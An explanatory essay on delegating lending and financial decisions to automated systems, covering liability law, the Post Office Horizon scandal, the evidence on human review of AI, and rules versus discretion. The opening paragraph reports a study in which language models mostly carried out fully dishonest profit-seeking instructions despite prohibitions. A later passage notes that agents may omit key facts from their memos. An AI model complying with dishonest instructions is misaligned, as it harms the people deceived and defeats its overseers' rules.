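Turning a dial towards profit lets someone cheat without spelling out the lie, as they would have to when writing a rule. Bank executives who might never order staff to close sound firms could get the same result by setting a system to "maximise recoveries". The system is also more likely than staff to comply with a dishonest instruction. When participants in the study gave fully dishonest instructions to other people, fewer than half of those people complied, while the language models mostly did. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the task involved die rolls, so nobody's livelihood was at stake. A banker who could picture the closed factory might behave better than these participants, or might be under much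 more pressure to produce a profit.

### What the law asks of lenders and their suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, keeps financial firms fully responsible for their legal obligations when they buy computing services from suppliers. US regulators took a similar position on outside suppliers in 2023. These rules make the bank answerable to its supervisor, but they don't by themselves entitle the manufacturer to compensation.

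The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, says that sound practice includes testing a vendor's model even if the vendor keeps its code secret. It also recommends "effective challenge", or criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get the model changed. But the guidance isn't binding, so supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

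The guidance is also narrow in scope. It excludes generative and agentic AI, although the agencies plan to request information on these systems, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). It also excludes software that applies fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so it might not cover a program that calls in every loan more than thirty days late. The guidance is mainly about harm to the bank, such as financial losses and errors in its accounts. The manufacturer's closure hardly counts as harm by that standard, because the bank got all its money back.

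The bank's own records may help the manufacturer more. Suppose the owner's email about the late-paying customer triggered an alert that nobody opened. Legal 500 notes that an alert doesn't automatically count as legal knowledge or oblige a lender to protect the borrower. But the alert and the log of responses can be evidence that the bank's controls failed or that it departed from its own policy.

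The manufacturer would find it harder to claim against the vendor or the data supplier, because it has no contract with either. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 2026, treats software as a product, but it compensates only individuals, for harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, and excludes purely financial loss. The bank does have a contract with the vendor, but suppose the vendor charges €200,000 a year and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. Even if the bank had to pay €3 million for the closure, it could recover only €200,000, which gives the vendor little reason to make its model safer for borrowers.

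Australian courts have treated the design of a harmful system as misconduct in itself. In *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), a college had removed enrolment checks that protected people from taking on large debts for courses that did them no good. Mondaq's *When Systems Decide*, a commentary by lawyers, explains that the High Court upheld a finding of unconscionable conduct without requiring proof that anyone intended the harm. The harm was foreseeable, and the college had removed the safeguards against it. The court also upheld the liability of an executive, Wills.

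Mondaq expects the same reasoning to apply to automated decisions about credit and debt collection. A bank would resemble the college if it used to call every borrower before ending a loan and stopped calling to save 150 hours a year. The comparison is weaker for a bank that never made the calls, because it didn't remove an existing step. The case didn't involve AI, so it's still uncertain how far courts will extend it.

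### Can a board leave the decision to a system?

Chief Justice Bell of New South Wales (2026) says in a lecture, *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, that directors of Australian companies have no power to delegate decisions to an AI system. The law lets them delegate to a committee, another director, an employee or any other person, and software isn't a person.

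Directors can still delegate to a manager who then uses AI. They are then responsible for what the manager does as if they had done it themselves, unless they had reasonable grounds to trust the manager's competence and made any inquiries the situation called for. Bell leaves open whether this exception protects them if the manager just passes the task to a system. He suggests that boards require managers to disclose when they have used AI and how they checked its output.

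Directors who rely on advice usually have to assess it independently, which is difficult if nobody can trace how a system reached its conclusion. Australia's business judgment rule protects directors who make informed decisions in good faith and rationally believe those decisions serve the company. Bell finds it extremely doubtful that the rule would protect a director who simply adopted an AI system's recommendation. But he also reports the view that directors may sometimes have to use AI to be well enough informed, so avoiding it may not be safe either. His lecture doesn't bind any court, and he leaves many of these points for future cases.

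The Australian case *ASIC v Bekier* concerns how far a board can rely on its executives. In March 2026, the Federal Court found that two former executives of the casino company Star Entertainment had breached their duty of care. The former chief executive received a penalty of A$700,000 and a six-year ban, and the former general counsel A$400,000 and seven years (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, *ASIC v Bekier*, 2026). The regulator's case against the non-executive directors failed. According to Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result*, the directors were entitled to rely on those two executives to report serious risks, and some of the relevant information was buried in appendices.

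If software prepares the board's papers, a summary could leave out the wrongful closures even though no executive hid them. The directors might then escape liability, and there would be no one like Star's chief executive to penalise. AICD's *AI and board reporting* quotes Michael Lee, the judge in the case, as saying that how board papers are read may change, but analysing and understanding the information remains a core function of a board. He also thought boards should adopt formal policies on AI instead of tolerating its informal use.

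The duties of the manufacturer's own directors shift as the firm approaches insolvency. In *BTI v Sequana* (2022), the UK Supreme Court held that directors must consider creditors' interests once the company is insolvent or close to it, or an insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. Those interests get more weight as the company's position worsens, and they come first once insolvent liquidation is inevitable.

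A system with a fixed objective can miss this shift. Suppose the manufacturer's planning software is set to maximise what the owners receive. They get €1.5 million if the firm carries on and recovers, but nothing if it fails or liquidates today. The software will therefore recommend carrying on even if the chance of recovery is 5%. At those odds, the creditors would receive €2.125 million on average if the firm carried on, compared with €3 million if it liquidated today. Waiting makes sense for them only if the chance of recovery is at least 40%. Directors who follow the software could cost the creditors €875,000 on average, and a liquidator could use its warnings of distress to argue that the directors should have known better.

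UK law requires directors to exercise independent judgement, so they can treat a software forecast as one piece of evidence but can't let the software decide for them. In *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020), John Armour and Horst Eidenmüller expect the first companies run entirely by AI to be subsidiaries with very limited tasks, and argue that company law would have to become more like public regulation. A bank could use such a subsidiary to limit its liability. If it moved its loan decisions into one with €500,000 in capital, that sum might be all that the people harmed by those decisions could claim.

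Making the system a legal person carries a similar risk. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares AI agents to ships, which a court can seize and sell to pay for damage when the owner is out of reach. A court could likewise seize an agent's operating funds. The paper's main example is an agent that pays for its own servers and outlives its owner. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) instead proposes finding such an agent a new owner, in some cases the first party to take control of it. The manufacturer's loan requires neither remedy, because the bank owns or licenses the system, chose to use it and has far more money than any agent would.

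### The Post Office and Horizon

The worst known case of this kind in Britain involved Horizon, an ordinary accounting program that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. A British subsidiary of the Japanese company Fujitsu supplied it. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches. The Post Office treated them as liable for any shortfall in their accounts, and Horizon calculated what the accounts should contain.

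Horizon had faults that could make money seem to disappear. One came to light in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland. The screen froze while the branch was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash, and each time a key was pressed again, Horizon recorded another delivery. It showed four deliveries, totalling £32,000, so £24,000 appeared to be missing. Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office denied for years.

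Many sub-postmasters reported that something was wrong, but investigators believed the software. The Post Office told callers that nobody else was having such problems. It acted as victim, investigator and prosecutor, so it didn't have to convince any outside body before taking a case to court. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Defendants needed that evidence, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records.

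Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times about his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He couldn't afford a lawyer, lost in 2007, had to pay £321,000 in legal costs and went bankrupt. Seema Misra was pregnant when a court sent her to prison in 2010 for a theft she hadn't committed. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, and many others paid the supposed shortfalls out of their savings. In July 2025, the first report of Sir Wyn Williams's public inquiry found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

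Bell cites Horizon as a warning about automated decision-making. People decided whom to prosecute, but they treated Horizon's figures as proof of theft, so the software in effect came close to making the decision. The case doesn't fit Matthias's account, because Horizon didn't learn and its faults could be understood. The inquiry found that some senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version could produce errors, yet the organisation kept insisting that its data were accurate. There were people to blame, but for twenty years nobody had both the evidence and a reason to look at it.

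The remedies came separately and late. Sub-postmasters got an explanation in December 2019, when the High Court ruled in a case brought by 555 of them that Horizon's faults had caused false shortfalls. The Post Office settled that case for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took most of it. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. By June 2025 victims had received more than £1 billion in compensation, mostly from taxpayers. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's former chief executive, lost her royal honour. Fujitsu's European head told MPs in January 2024 that the company had a moral obligation to contribute to the compensation. When the inquiry reported, Fujitsu still hadn't paid, and prosecutors had charged nobody at either company.

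The manufacturer's owner could face the same problem of proof as the sub-postmasters. The bank holds the false record and the system's logs, and like the Post Office it has little to gain from finding its own mistake. In January 2025 the UK government asked for views on changing the presumption that computers work properly. If courts required an organisation that relies on a computer record to produce the logs behind it, the owner could trace the "cancelled" order to the data supplier's wrong code without having to guess where the error was.

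## Does human review make the delegation acceptable?

Human review can improve an automated decision if the reviewer has information that the system lacks, or can get it. Experiments suggest that review otherwise adds little and sometimes makes decisions worse. A manager at the bank that closed the steel-fittings manufacturer reviewed and approved the demand, but she had only ten minutes and a one-page summary that repeated the false record.

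Institutions use human review to catch errors, such as the false record, and to add knowledge the system lacks, such as the news that the late customer has now paid. They also use it to show the borrower respect by having someone listen to him, and to make a particular person responsible for the result. A review can succeed at one of these and fail at the rest. For example, a manager who listens to the borrower for an hour but can't stop the demand shows him respect but doesn't keep his firm from closing.

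### Catching errors

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested how well people and an AI system check facts together. About 2,000 people in the United States judged whether statements written from Wikipedia text were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The AI system was GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. It had no web access and estimated the probability that each statement was true.

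| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when it is confident, people alone otherwise | 74.7% |
| The AI when it is confident, people who see its estimate otherwise | 74.9% |

People who saw the estimate did about as well as if they had copied it, scoring slightly lower here and slightly higher, at 73.5%, in an earlier round with other participants. Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than having people review all of them.

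The main problem was overconfidence. When participants in the earlier round called a statement definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was most unsure, although this reduced their accuracy only modestly. The shorter reviews still matter for a bank, because a false record can make a system confidently wrong, and reviewers may check those files least carefully.

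Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If a bank delegates loan decisions because the system makes fewer mistakes than its staff, having staff review those decisions may therefore add mistakes.

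Using expert reviewers may not solve the problem. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), a study of radiologists, found that it is usually best to have either the AI or a person decide a case alone, rather than a person with AI assistance. The radiologists judged their own ability fairly well but gave the AI's estimates too little weight.

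Unlike the AI, people in the fact-checking experiment could look things up. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky also estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model with web access. They predict that people would still do better than the model on 13.9% of statements, but by so little that leaving those statements to people would hardly improve the overall result.

### What loan officers add

Lending differs from fact-checking because an officer can learn things about a borrower that aren't written down. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran a randomised trial with 428 suppliers that sell goods on credit. All used a machine-learning model that scored their customers and recommended a credit limit for each. Half also got a slider to adjust the limit using their own expertise and private information. Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among the suppliers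 with the slider.

The gain came mostly from private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or firms on social media, and it led to more late payment among customers that many suppliers were competing for. The suppliers may have accepted that risk to win business, since orders grew much more among those with the slider.

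Some suppliers without the slider could also depart from the model's advice, so the trial compared more discretion with less. The trial was also short, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. Costello sat on the advisory board of the company that supplied the model.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied about 18,500 loans from a small-business lender in China. An AI system had decided all the lender's applications from 2021 to mid-2023. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the system could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk, and it refused so many applicants that the company brought loan officers back. An officer now reads the system's report, meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the decision.

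The system had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved. Officers did better than the system's proposed terms on 52% of loans, but some very bad decisions made their average profit lower than the system's by about 0.5% of the loan amount.

That comparison probably makes the system look better than it is. It assumes that borrowers would have repaid as reliably at the system's average interest rate of about 18% as they did at the officers' 14.5%, although higher instalments make default more likely. It also applies the system's proposed terms to loans the system would have refused, so it is weak evidence of whether overriding those refusals was profitable. And it counts the lower rate only as lost profit, although borrowers benefit from it.

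The study found that officers added more value when their notes recorded things the system couldn't easily measure, such as a son's willingness to help pay the interest. They did worse when they had personal ties to the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or decided late on a Friday. They also did worse when they were tired or dealing with an unfamiliar industry. In July 2024 the company began to judge officers explicitly by the defaults on their loans. After that, they made better use of what they learned from applicants, and most conflicts of interest did less damage, but fatigue and complexity did more.

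How a lender presents the system's advice may matter too. In a field experiment by Tian Lu, *The Power of Disagreement*, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI system's recommendations, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

These results give mixed support to the common practice of leaving easy cases to the system and hard ones to people. In the car-loan experiment, Jansen and colleagues found that people did worst on the riskier and more complex loans. Yet the suppliers' discretion helped most with the firms that were hardest to assess. This is probably because files can be hard for different reasons. Software is better at weighing many facts that interact in complicated ways, but if the file lacks a crucial fact, a person may be able to get it by phoning the borrower.

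### Two opinions from one set of accounts

Suppose that 10% of a bank's borrowers default on average. The model gives one borrower a 30% chance of default, and the reviewing officer separately arrives at the same figure. If both estimates are based on the same accounts, the officer's review has added no information and the best estimate is still 30%. If they are based on unrelated evidence, such as the accounts for one and a factory visit for the other, the combined chance is about 62%, because each estimate reflects a separate reason for concern.

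The bank can't distinguish these situations using only the two percentages. People often can't distinguish them either. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring says that people fail to account for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. A reviewer who makes this mistake will treat the model's agreement with her as confirmation even when both relied on the same outdated figures.

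*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves a related result about fixed rules for turning several judges' probabilities into one yes-or-no decision. To do at least as well as the worst judge in every possible situation, such a rule must follow the same judge unless another is entirely certain. A bank therefore can't average its officer's opinion with its model's and assume the result is safer. Review can still be useful, because the bank can study how its officers' information relates to the model's.

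### Yellow lights in German banks

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) examines how human review works in German consumer lending. It maps how a loan decision moves through a bank, based on a roundtable with 13 experts and later interviews with 19 people, ten of whom worked for lenders.

The banks in the study used fairly simple rule-based systems for loans of up to about €1 million. A green light meant that the front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan, and a red light meant that she should reject it. If the system couldn't reach a clear recommendation, it showed a yellow light, and the adviser passed the application to a risk analyst. The analyst considered additional information and could decide largely independently of the system.

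Staff can also bypass the system for unusual cases. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment easily covered the gap, but the system classified him as having no income. Another banker recalled parents on parental leave who got a home loan only because an employee processed it by hand.

The same freedom can hurt applicants. An adviser said colleagues in the credit department sometimes reject a sound customer because the bank once had a default in that industry. A researcher described a lender that refuses loans when an employee has a bad gut feeling, even if everything else looks good.

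Züger and colleagues recommend that other automated systems copy the yellow light. They interviewed staff about how they think review works but didn't measure whether it led to better decisions, and they call for comparisons with full automation. The yellow light also depends on the system detecting its own uncertainty. The man with the severance payment and the manufacturer with the false record might both get a confident red light. Someone would then have to notice that the case is unusual, which becomes less likely as applications move to online forms with no space for an explanation.

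### Respect and responsibility

There is much less evidence on whether human review shows respect for the people being judged. Züger and colleagues cite research in which people initially trusted decisions more when a human took part. But a review that never changes a decision could increase trust just as much, and borrowers would then be trusting a safeguard that doesn't protect them. The Chinese lender's half-hour meeting is closer to a real hearing, because applicants speak to the decision-maker before she decides. Chen and colleagues measured the meeting's value in profit, so their results don't show whether refused applicants felt better treated.

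Adding a reviewer makes it easy to name someone who approved the decision, but holding her responsible may still be unfair. People easily blame the human closest to a decision, and Züger and colleagues argue that reviewers shouldn't be liable unless they can influence the outcome. Drawing on work by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and others, they add that laws and job instructions rarely specify a reviewer's purpose, so she is unlikely to achieve it. If the bank wants the manager to answer for wrongful closures, it has to tell her so and give her the power to prevent them.

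### What a reviewer needs

The manager at the manufacturer's bank needed more time to review each loan. The bank calls in 300 loans a year, so ten-minute reviews take 50 hours. Two-hour reviews would take 600 hours, about a third of one employee's year, and would let her read the correspondence and call the owner. A board that considers this too expensive is deciding how much to spend on protecting borrowers, and it should make that decision openly.

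She also needed information from outside the system. Calling the owner is more useful than spending another hour on the summary. She may do better if she forms her own view before she sees the recommendation, because she can't then use it as a reason to stop looking. The fact-checking experiment suggests that withholding the recommendation does little harm to accuracy. When people weren't shown the AI's estimates for statements on which its confidence was low, overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

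A competent reviewer understands the system as well as the business. Züger and colleagues found bank staff who thought they were working with AI when the software only followed fixed rules. A reviewer who overestimates the system may assume its output reflects information that it has no field for.

Finally, she needs the authority to change the outcome and no penalty for using it. Suppose she stops ten demands against firms that each have a 70% chance of recovery. On average, three of those firms fail, and the losses appear under her name. If she approves all ten demands, about seven firms close that would have recovered, but nobody can prove it. A bank that counts only visible losses therefore teaches its reviewers to agree with "exit". It could instead examine a sample of her approvals as well as her refusals, and judge both by what she could have known at the time.

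### When the adviser becomes the decider

Even a conscientious reviewer with full authority can end up following the system every time. Suppose the system is right in 95% of cases, she is right in 80%, and their errors are unrelated. Over 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, they would disagree on 230. If she overruled the system each time they disagreed, she would fix 40 mistakes and make 190.

If the system's accuracy improves to 99%, the reviewer is right in only 8 of 206 disagreements. Unless she can check a particular recommendation, her best policy is to defer to the system even if nobody pressures her to, which in effect lets the system make the decision.

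The reviewer has better grounds for overruling the system when the disagreement is about a fact she can verify. She can't confirm that a firm has an 18% chance of default, but she can find out whether its customer cancelled an order. If the customer confirms in writing that it did not cancel, the system's 99% record is no reason to doubt the letter. A bank can preserve some real review by having its systems list the facts that would change the recommendation, so the reviewer knows what to check.

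This is harder with an AI agent, whose recommendation may come at the end of a long series of steps. Hadfield and Koh point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that we can't be sure what goal such an agent is pursuing. The manager could confirm every figure in the agent's memo and still not notice that the memo left out the customer's promise to pay. Showing people the intermediate steps doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 participants checked facts with an AI system that broke the task into steps. They put some effort into examining the steps and supporting documents, but averaged 66% correct, compared with 70% for the AI alone.

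Reviewers may also lose the skill and motivation to disagree with the system. An officer who no longer assesses firms herself gets little practice at judging them. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, models an organisation that chooses whether a person or an AI has the final say. If the organisation wants the person to put effort into investigating, it is more likely to give her the decision, and it may invest less in making the AI reliable. Borrowers, however, want both a careful reviewer and a reliable system.

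### Does review legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. It argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, so the policies create a false sense of security. They make it easier to adopt faulty systems, and they let agencies and vendors avoid accountability by pointing to the human who was supposed to be in control.

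The same argument applies to banks. Suppose a bank's board would never let its system call in loans without human approval, but agrees to use it because a manager approves each demand. If she changes only three of 300 recommendations a year, the system may be calling in loans almost on its own, which the board meant to rule out. The board can't cite her review as a reason to trust the system unless it knows whether she changes so few because the system is good or because she can't spot its mistakes.

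Supporters of review can answer that Green's evidence counts mainly against asking people to oversee every decision. In the fact-checking experiment, giving people only the uncertain statements raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points over the AI alone. The suppliers' knowledge helped with the firms the model had little information about. Reviewing unusual or severe cases can therefore be worthwhile even if routine approval isn't.

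This reply is convincing, but it concedes Green's main point that an institution has to show that its form of review works. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence for the proposed oversight, and to submit both to democratic approval before adoption. A private bank has no voters to approve its plans, but it can gather the evidence. It could plant test files with known errors among the real ones and count how many its reviewers catch. If the manager approves most of the planted files, her review gives little protection against errors.

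### Four ways to spend 500 hours

A bank has to decide where its reviewers' time is most useful. The table compares four ways to use 500 hours of review at a bank that makes 10,000 automated lending decisions a year.

| What people review | What 500 hours pays for | Most likely to find | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | Three minutes per file | Obvious slips | Anything that takes a phone call |
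| Appeals | One hour for each of 500 appeals | Facts only the borrower knows | Borrowers who don't appeal; bad loans the system approved |
| A random sample | Two hours for each of 250 files | Faults that recur | Rare faults |
| The rules | About three months of one person's work | A bad objective or cut-off | A false record in one file |

At this budget, reviewing every decision is probably the weakest protection. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) notes that having a person make each decision doesn't scale to large numbers of cases. It instead tests having people decide in advance which kinds of content moderation cases to leave to the model.

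Appeals bring in new information because the borrower has a reason to supply it. They can also add errors, and they come too late for a firm if the bank withdraws its credit before the appeal is decided.

Reviewing random samples of decisions is the best way to learn how often the system is wrong. A sample of 250 will almost certainly include an example of a fault that affects 2% of decisions, but has only about a 22% chance of including one that affects 0.1%. A lender can also use samples to determine which decisions need no individual review. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) works out how much expert checking an organisation needs before it can release an AI system's answers without review and still meet its experts' standards. The amount depends on how good the system is. In the simplest case, a lender that checks 300 random decisions and finds no errors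 can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. It must keep sampling after that because borrowers and the economy change.

Only a review of the rules can address whose losses count. The manager could override the system for one firm, but the board or, in insolvency, a legislature would have to change its objective for every borrower.

The four forms of review work best together, since each finds errors the others miss. A lender could review its rules every year, sample its small loans, hear appeals from refused applicants, and keep full individual review for decisions that could put a firm out of business. The potential harm from an error should trigger that full review, even if the system reports no uncertainty, because a false record can lead it to a wrong decision without raising its reported uncertainty.

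## Should some decisions run automatically, with nobody able to stop them?

A reviewer who can stop a decision can also give in to pressure. If a bank or a government can always rescue a failing firm, people will press it to do so, and a firm that expects a rescue has less reason to be careful. A rule that nobody can override removes that pressure. This is a good reason to deny people the power to forgive a debt, but not the power to correct a false record.

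### A refusal that nobody believes

Suppose a government announces that it won't rescue failing manufacturers. The owners of one large employer then choose between two plans. The cautious plan earns them €2 million for certain. The risky plan earns them €5 million half the time. The other half of the time, the firm fails and they lose the €3 million they invested unless the government rescues it. The table gives the owners' average result.

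| | Cautious plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| They expect no rescue | +€2 million | +€1 million |
| They expect a rescue | +€2 million | +€2.5 million |

If the owners believe the announcement, they choose the cautious plan. But suppose they take the risk and the firm fails. Closing it would cost its workers and town €10 million, while a rescue would cost taxpayers €4 million, so the government breaks its promise. The owners can foresee this, so they choose the risky plan. That costs taxpayers €2 million on average, even though a rescue is the better choice whenever the firm fails.

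*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) made this problem famous among economists. In one of its examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. It can say that it won't protect any houses built there, but once they exist, its best choice is to build dams. People expect this, so they build. The earlier case for discretion overlooked how people behave when they know the policymaker is free to choose. As Stanley Fischer noted in 1988, discretion had seemed at least as good as any rule before 1977, because a free policymaker could always do what the rule prescribed. Nobody has to be foolish or corrupt for the problem to arise. According to *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003), it can occur even in a society of identical households.

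A commitment can also protect the weaker party. Kydland and Prescott suggest that a majority of workers might choose a constitution that stops them from seizing capitalists' wealth, because people save and invest more when their savings are safe, which raises wages. A bank could bind itself not to call in a loan as long as the borrower pays on time, so the borrower could risk buying a new machine.

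Laws and contracts can make the same commitments without software, but they are weaker than they look, because a parliament can repeal a law and a bank can waive a term in its own contract. A program with sole control of the money can reject a request before anyone has time to lobby. The program deters only owners who believe that nobody can switch it off, and they have good reason to doubt this if the bank runs it on its own computers.

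### When something unforeseen happens

Even a cautious firm can fail if, for example, a flood closes the only port it ships from. Under the rule, each such failure costs the workers and the town €10 million, even though a €4 million rescue would have prevented it. If the chance of such a failure is q, the rule costs the public €10 million × q on average, compared with €2 million if the government is free to rescue, so the rule is cheaper only if q is below 20%. In an ordinary year q might be 2%, and the rule would cost €200,000 on average. In a pandemic q could be far above 20% for thousands of cautious firms at once.

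A rule can allow for some of this. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that prescribe the same action in all circumstances from "activist" rules, which prescribe different actions in different circumstances. An activist rule could permit rescues whenever national output has fallen by 5%. That would cover a pandemic, but not a disaster that hits one region or an event that nobody thought to include.

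Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be hard to change "in all but emergency situations". Somebody then has to decide what counts as an emergency, and the mayor of a town about to lose its factory will say the closure is one. Kydland and Prescott also suggested that new rules take effect only after two years. A government could then fix a bad rule for the future but couldn't change it in time to save a particular firm, even a sound one that the rule was forcing to close.

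They preferred simple rules because everyone can see when a policymaker departs from one. Simplicity also matters for deterrence, because owners can't change their behaviour to avoid a refusal if they can't tell what a complicated predictive model will do.

I think the more serious objection is that the threat is meant for the owners but puts their employees' jobs at risk. A government can often avoid this by rescuing the firm and letting the owners lose their stake. In the example, the risky plan then earns the owners only €1 million on average even if they expect a rescue, so they choose the cautious one. The government can also keep this promise more easily, because breaking it wouldn't save any jobs. This works less well for a small firm whose owner is the only person who knows its customers.

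### How an exchange closes a losing bet

Cryptocurrency traders are already subject to rules that take effect without anyone's approval. Many trade perpetual futures, which are bets on a price with no end date. These allow high leverage, so a trader can bet many times her collateral. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 to bet $10,000 on a rising price.

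1. The price falls by 9%. The trader has lost $900 of her $1,000, which is the threshold at which the exchange's program takes over.
2. The program sells her position. If it gets a price no more than 10% below the starting price, her collateral covers the loss.
3. In a crash there are few buyers, and the forced sale itself pushes the price down. If the program sells at 12% below the starting price, the loss is $1,200, which is $200 more than she put up.
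4. The lower price takes other traders past their thresholds, and the program sells their positions too.
5. The exchange's insurance fund pays for the shortfalls until it runs out.
6. The exchange then closes the positions of traders who bet correctly, and uses some of their profit to cover what is still missing. This last step is called auto-deleveraging.

The winners have to lose something because their profits come from the losers, who can't pay. Exchanges with well over 95% of the trading volume decide whose positions to close first by multiplying each trader's profit by her leverage. A trader who is up 40% with leverage of ten would be closed out before one who is up 60% with leverage of five. The loss can be more than a missed profit, because someone who owns bitcoin and has bet on a fall as insurance loses that insurance in the middle of a crash.

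### 10 October 2025

That day, Donald Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. Bitcoin fell more than 14%, from $122,574 to $104,783, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. A trader with leverage of ten would have passed her threshold well before the price bottomed out. WisdomTree's *What's hot* (2025) reports that exchanges closed more than $19 billion of leveraged bets in 24 hours, wiping out over 1.6 million traders. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) calls it the largest single-day wipeout in crypto history.

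The $19 billion is the total size of the bets, including leverage, so the traders' own losses were much smaller. It averages about $12,000 per trader, and a trader with tenfold leverage would have put up $1,200 of that.

One exchange, Hyperliquid, publishes every forced trade. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, used its records to estimate how much further selling each forced sale triggered. If every dollar of forced selling triggers λ dollars more, an initial sale of V grows to

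total = V / (1 − λ).

If each dollar of forced sales triggers another 50 cents of them (a λ of 0.5), $100 million of forced sales becomes $200 million, and as λ approaches 1 the total grows without limit. Garcia Seuma found a λ of only about 0.1 to 0.2, which would turn $100 million into $111 to $125 million. So the selling within this exchange mostly came from one large shock that hit many thresholds at once. The exchange's backstop, which takes over failing positions without selling them on the open market, absorbed 63% of the forced sales and held λ down. The estimate comes from one event on one exchange, and it does not show whether forced sales there set off more on other exchanges.

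About 88% of the forced selling happened within half an hour. No person could have reviewed the positions in that time, so any pause would also have had to be automatic. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) points out that stock exchanges have automatic trading halts but crypto markets don't. If λ was as low as Garcia Seuma estimates, a halt on Hyperliquid alone would have prevented little of the selling, though it might have given some traders time to add collateral.

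Jenna Wright, an executive at LMAX Group, which runs trading venues, argues in *October’s crash shows crypto has come of age* that the market broadly passed a stress test. She may be right that the system as a whole held up, but the exchanges could still have shared out the losses unfairly.

### Who should cover the shortfall?

Hyperliquid used auto-deleveraging to close $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. Chitra, who works for the crypto risk-modelling firm Gauntlet, estimates that this took $45.0 million to $51.7 million more profit from winning traders than was needed to cover the shortfall. He also proves that no such rule can fully keep the exchange solvent, protect its revenue and treat traders fairly all at once. In his analysis, the fairest rule takes the same share of profit from every winning trader. If winners have made $100 million and $10 million is missing, each gives up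 10% of their profit. Most exchanges instead use a ranking, which can close a few traders' positions completely and leave the rest alone.

An autodeleveraging rule has to set how much of the shortfall the exchange pays and which traders bear the rest. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) separates these two choices, and *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) treats the second as a problem of minimising the exchange's risk. That makes the objective explicit, but minimising the exchange's risk may not produce an outcome that traders consider fair.

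Auto-deleveraging also shows that removing the override doesn't necessarily discourage recklessness. Traders who know that the winners will cover their losses have less reason to avoid big risks. The exchange has in effect committed itself to a rescue, and this encourages more risk-taking than if somebody could still refuse it.

In traditional finance, people usually settle such losses afterwards through legal processes, though traders who came out ahead can still lose their profits. In March 2022, soaring nickel prices threatened to exhaust the London Metal Exchange's resources for covering defaults, so its managers suspended trading and cancelled several hours of trades. Two financial firms that lost profits sued without success, but a court did examine the decision. Chitra also credits human intervention for emergency safeguards on Hyperliquid after earlier incidents, including a manipulation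 known as the JellyJelly attack. A fully decentralised exchange could hardly have responded that way.

The case for automatic liquidation is much weaker for a firm than for a bitcoin position. Bitcoin has a market price at every moment, and a trader whose position the exchange closed by mistake can buy it again with the compensation. Nobody can observe a steel-fittings manufacturer's value as a going concern, and its owners can't easily reassemble the workforce after a closure, even with compensation.

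### A machine for restructuring debts

Eidenmüller and Mayer want to use automation and advance commitment to save firms. They propose a Corporate Restructuring Machine, a private online platform where a company and its creditors could negotiate a workout. It would address two opposing problems.

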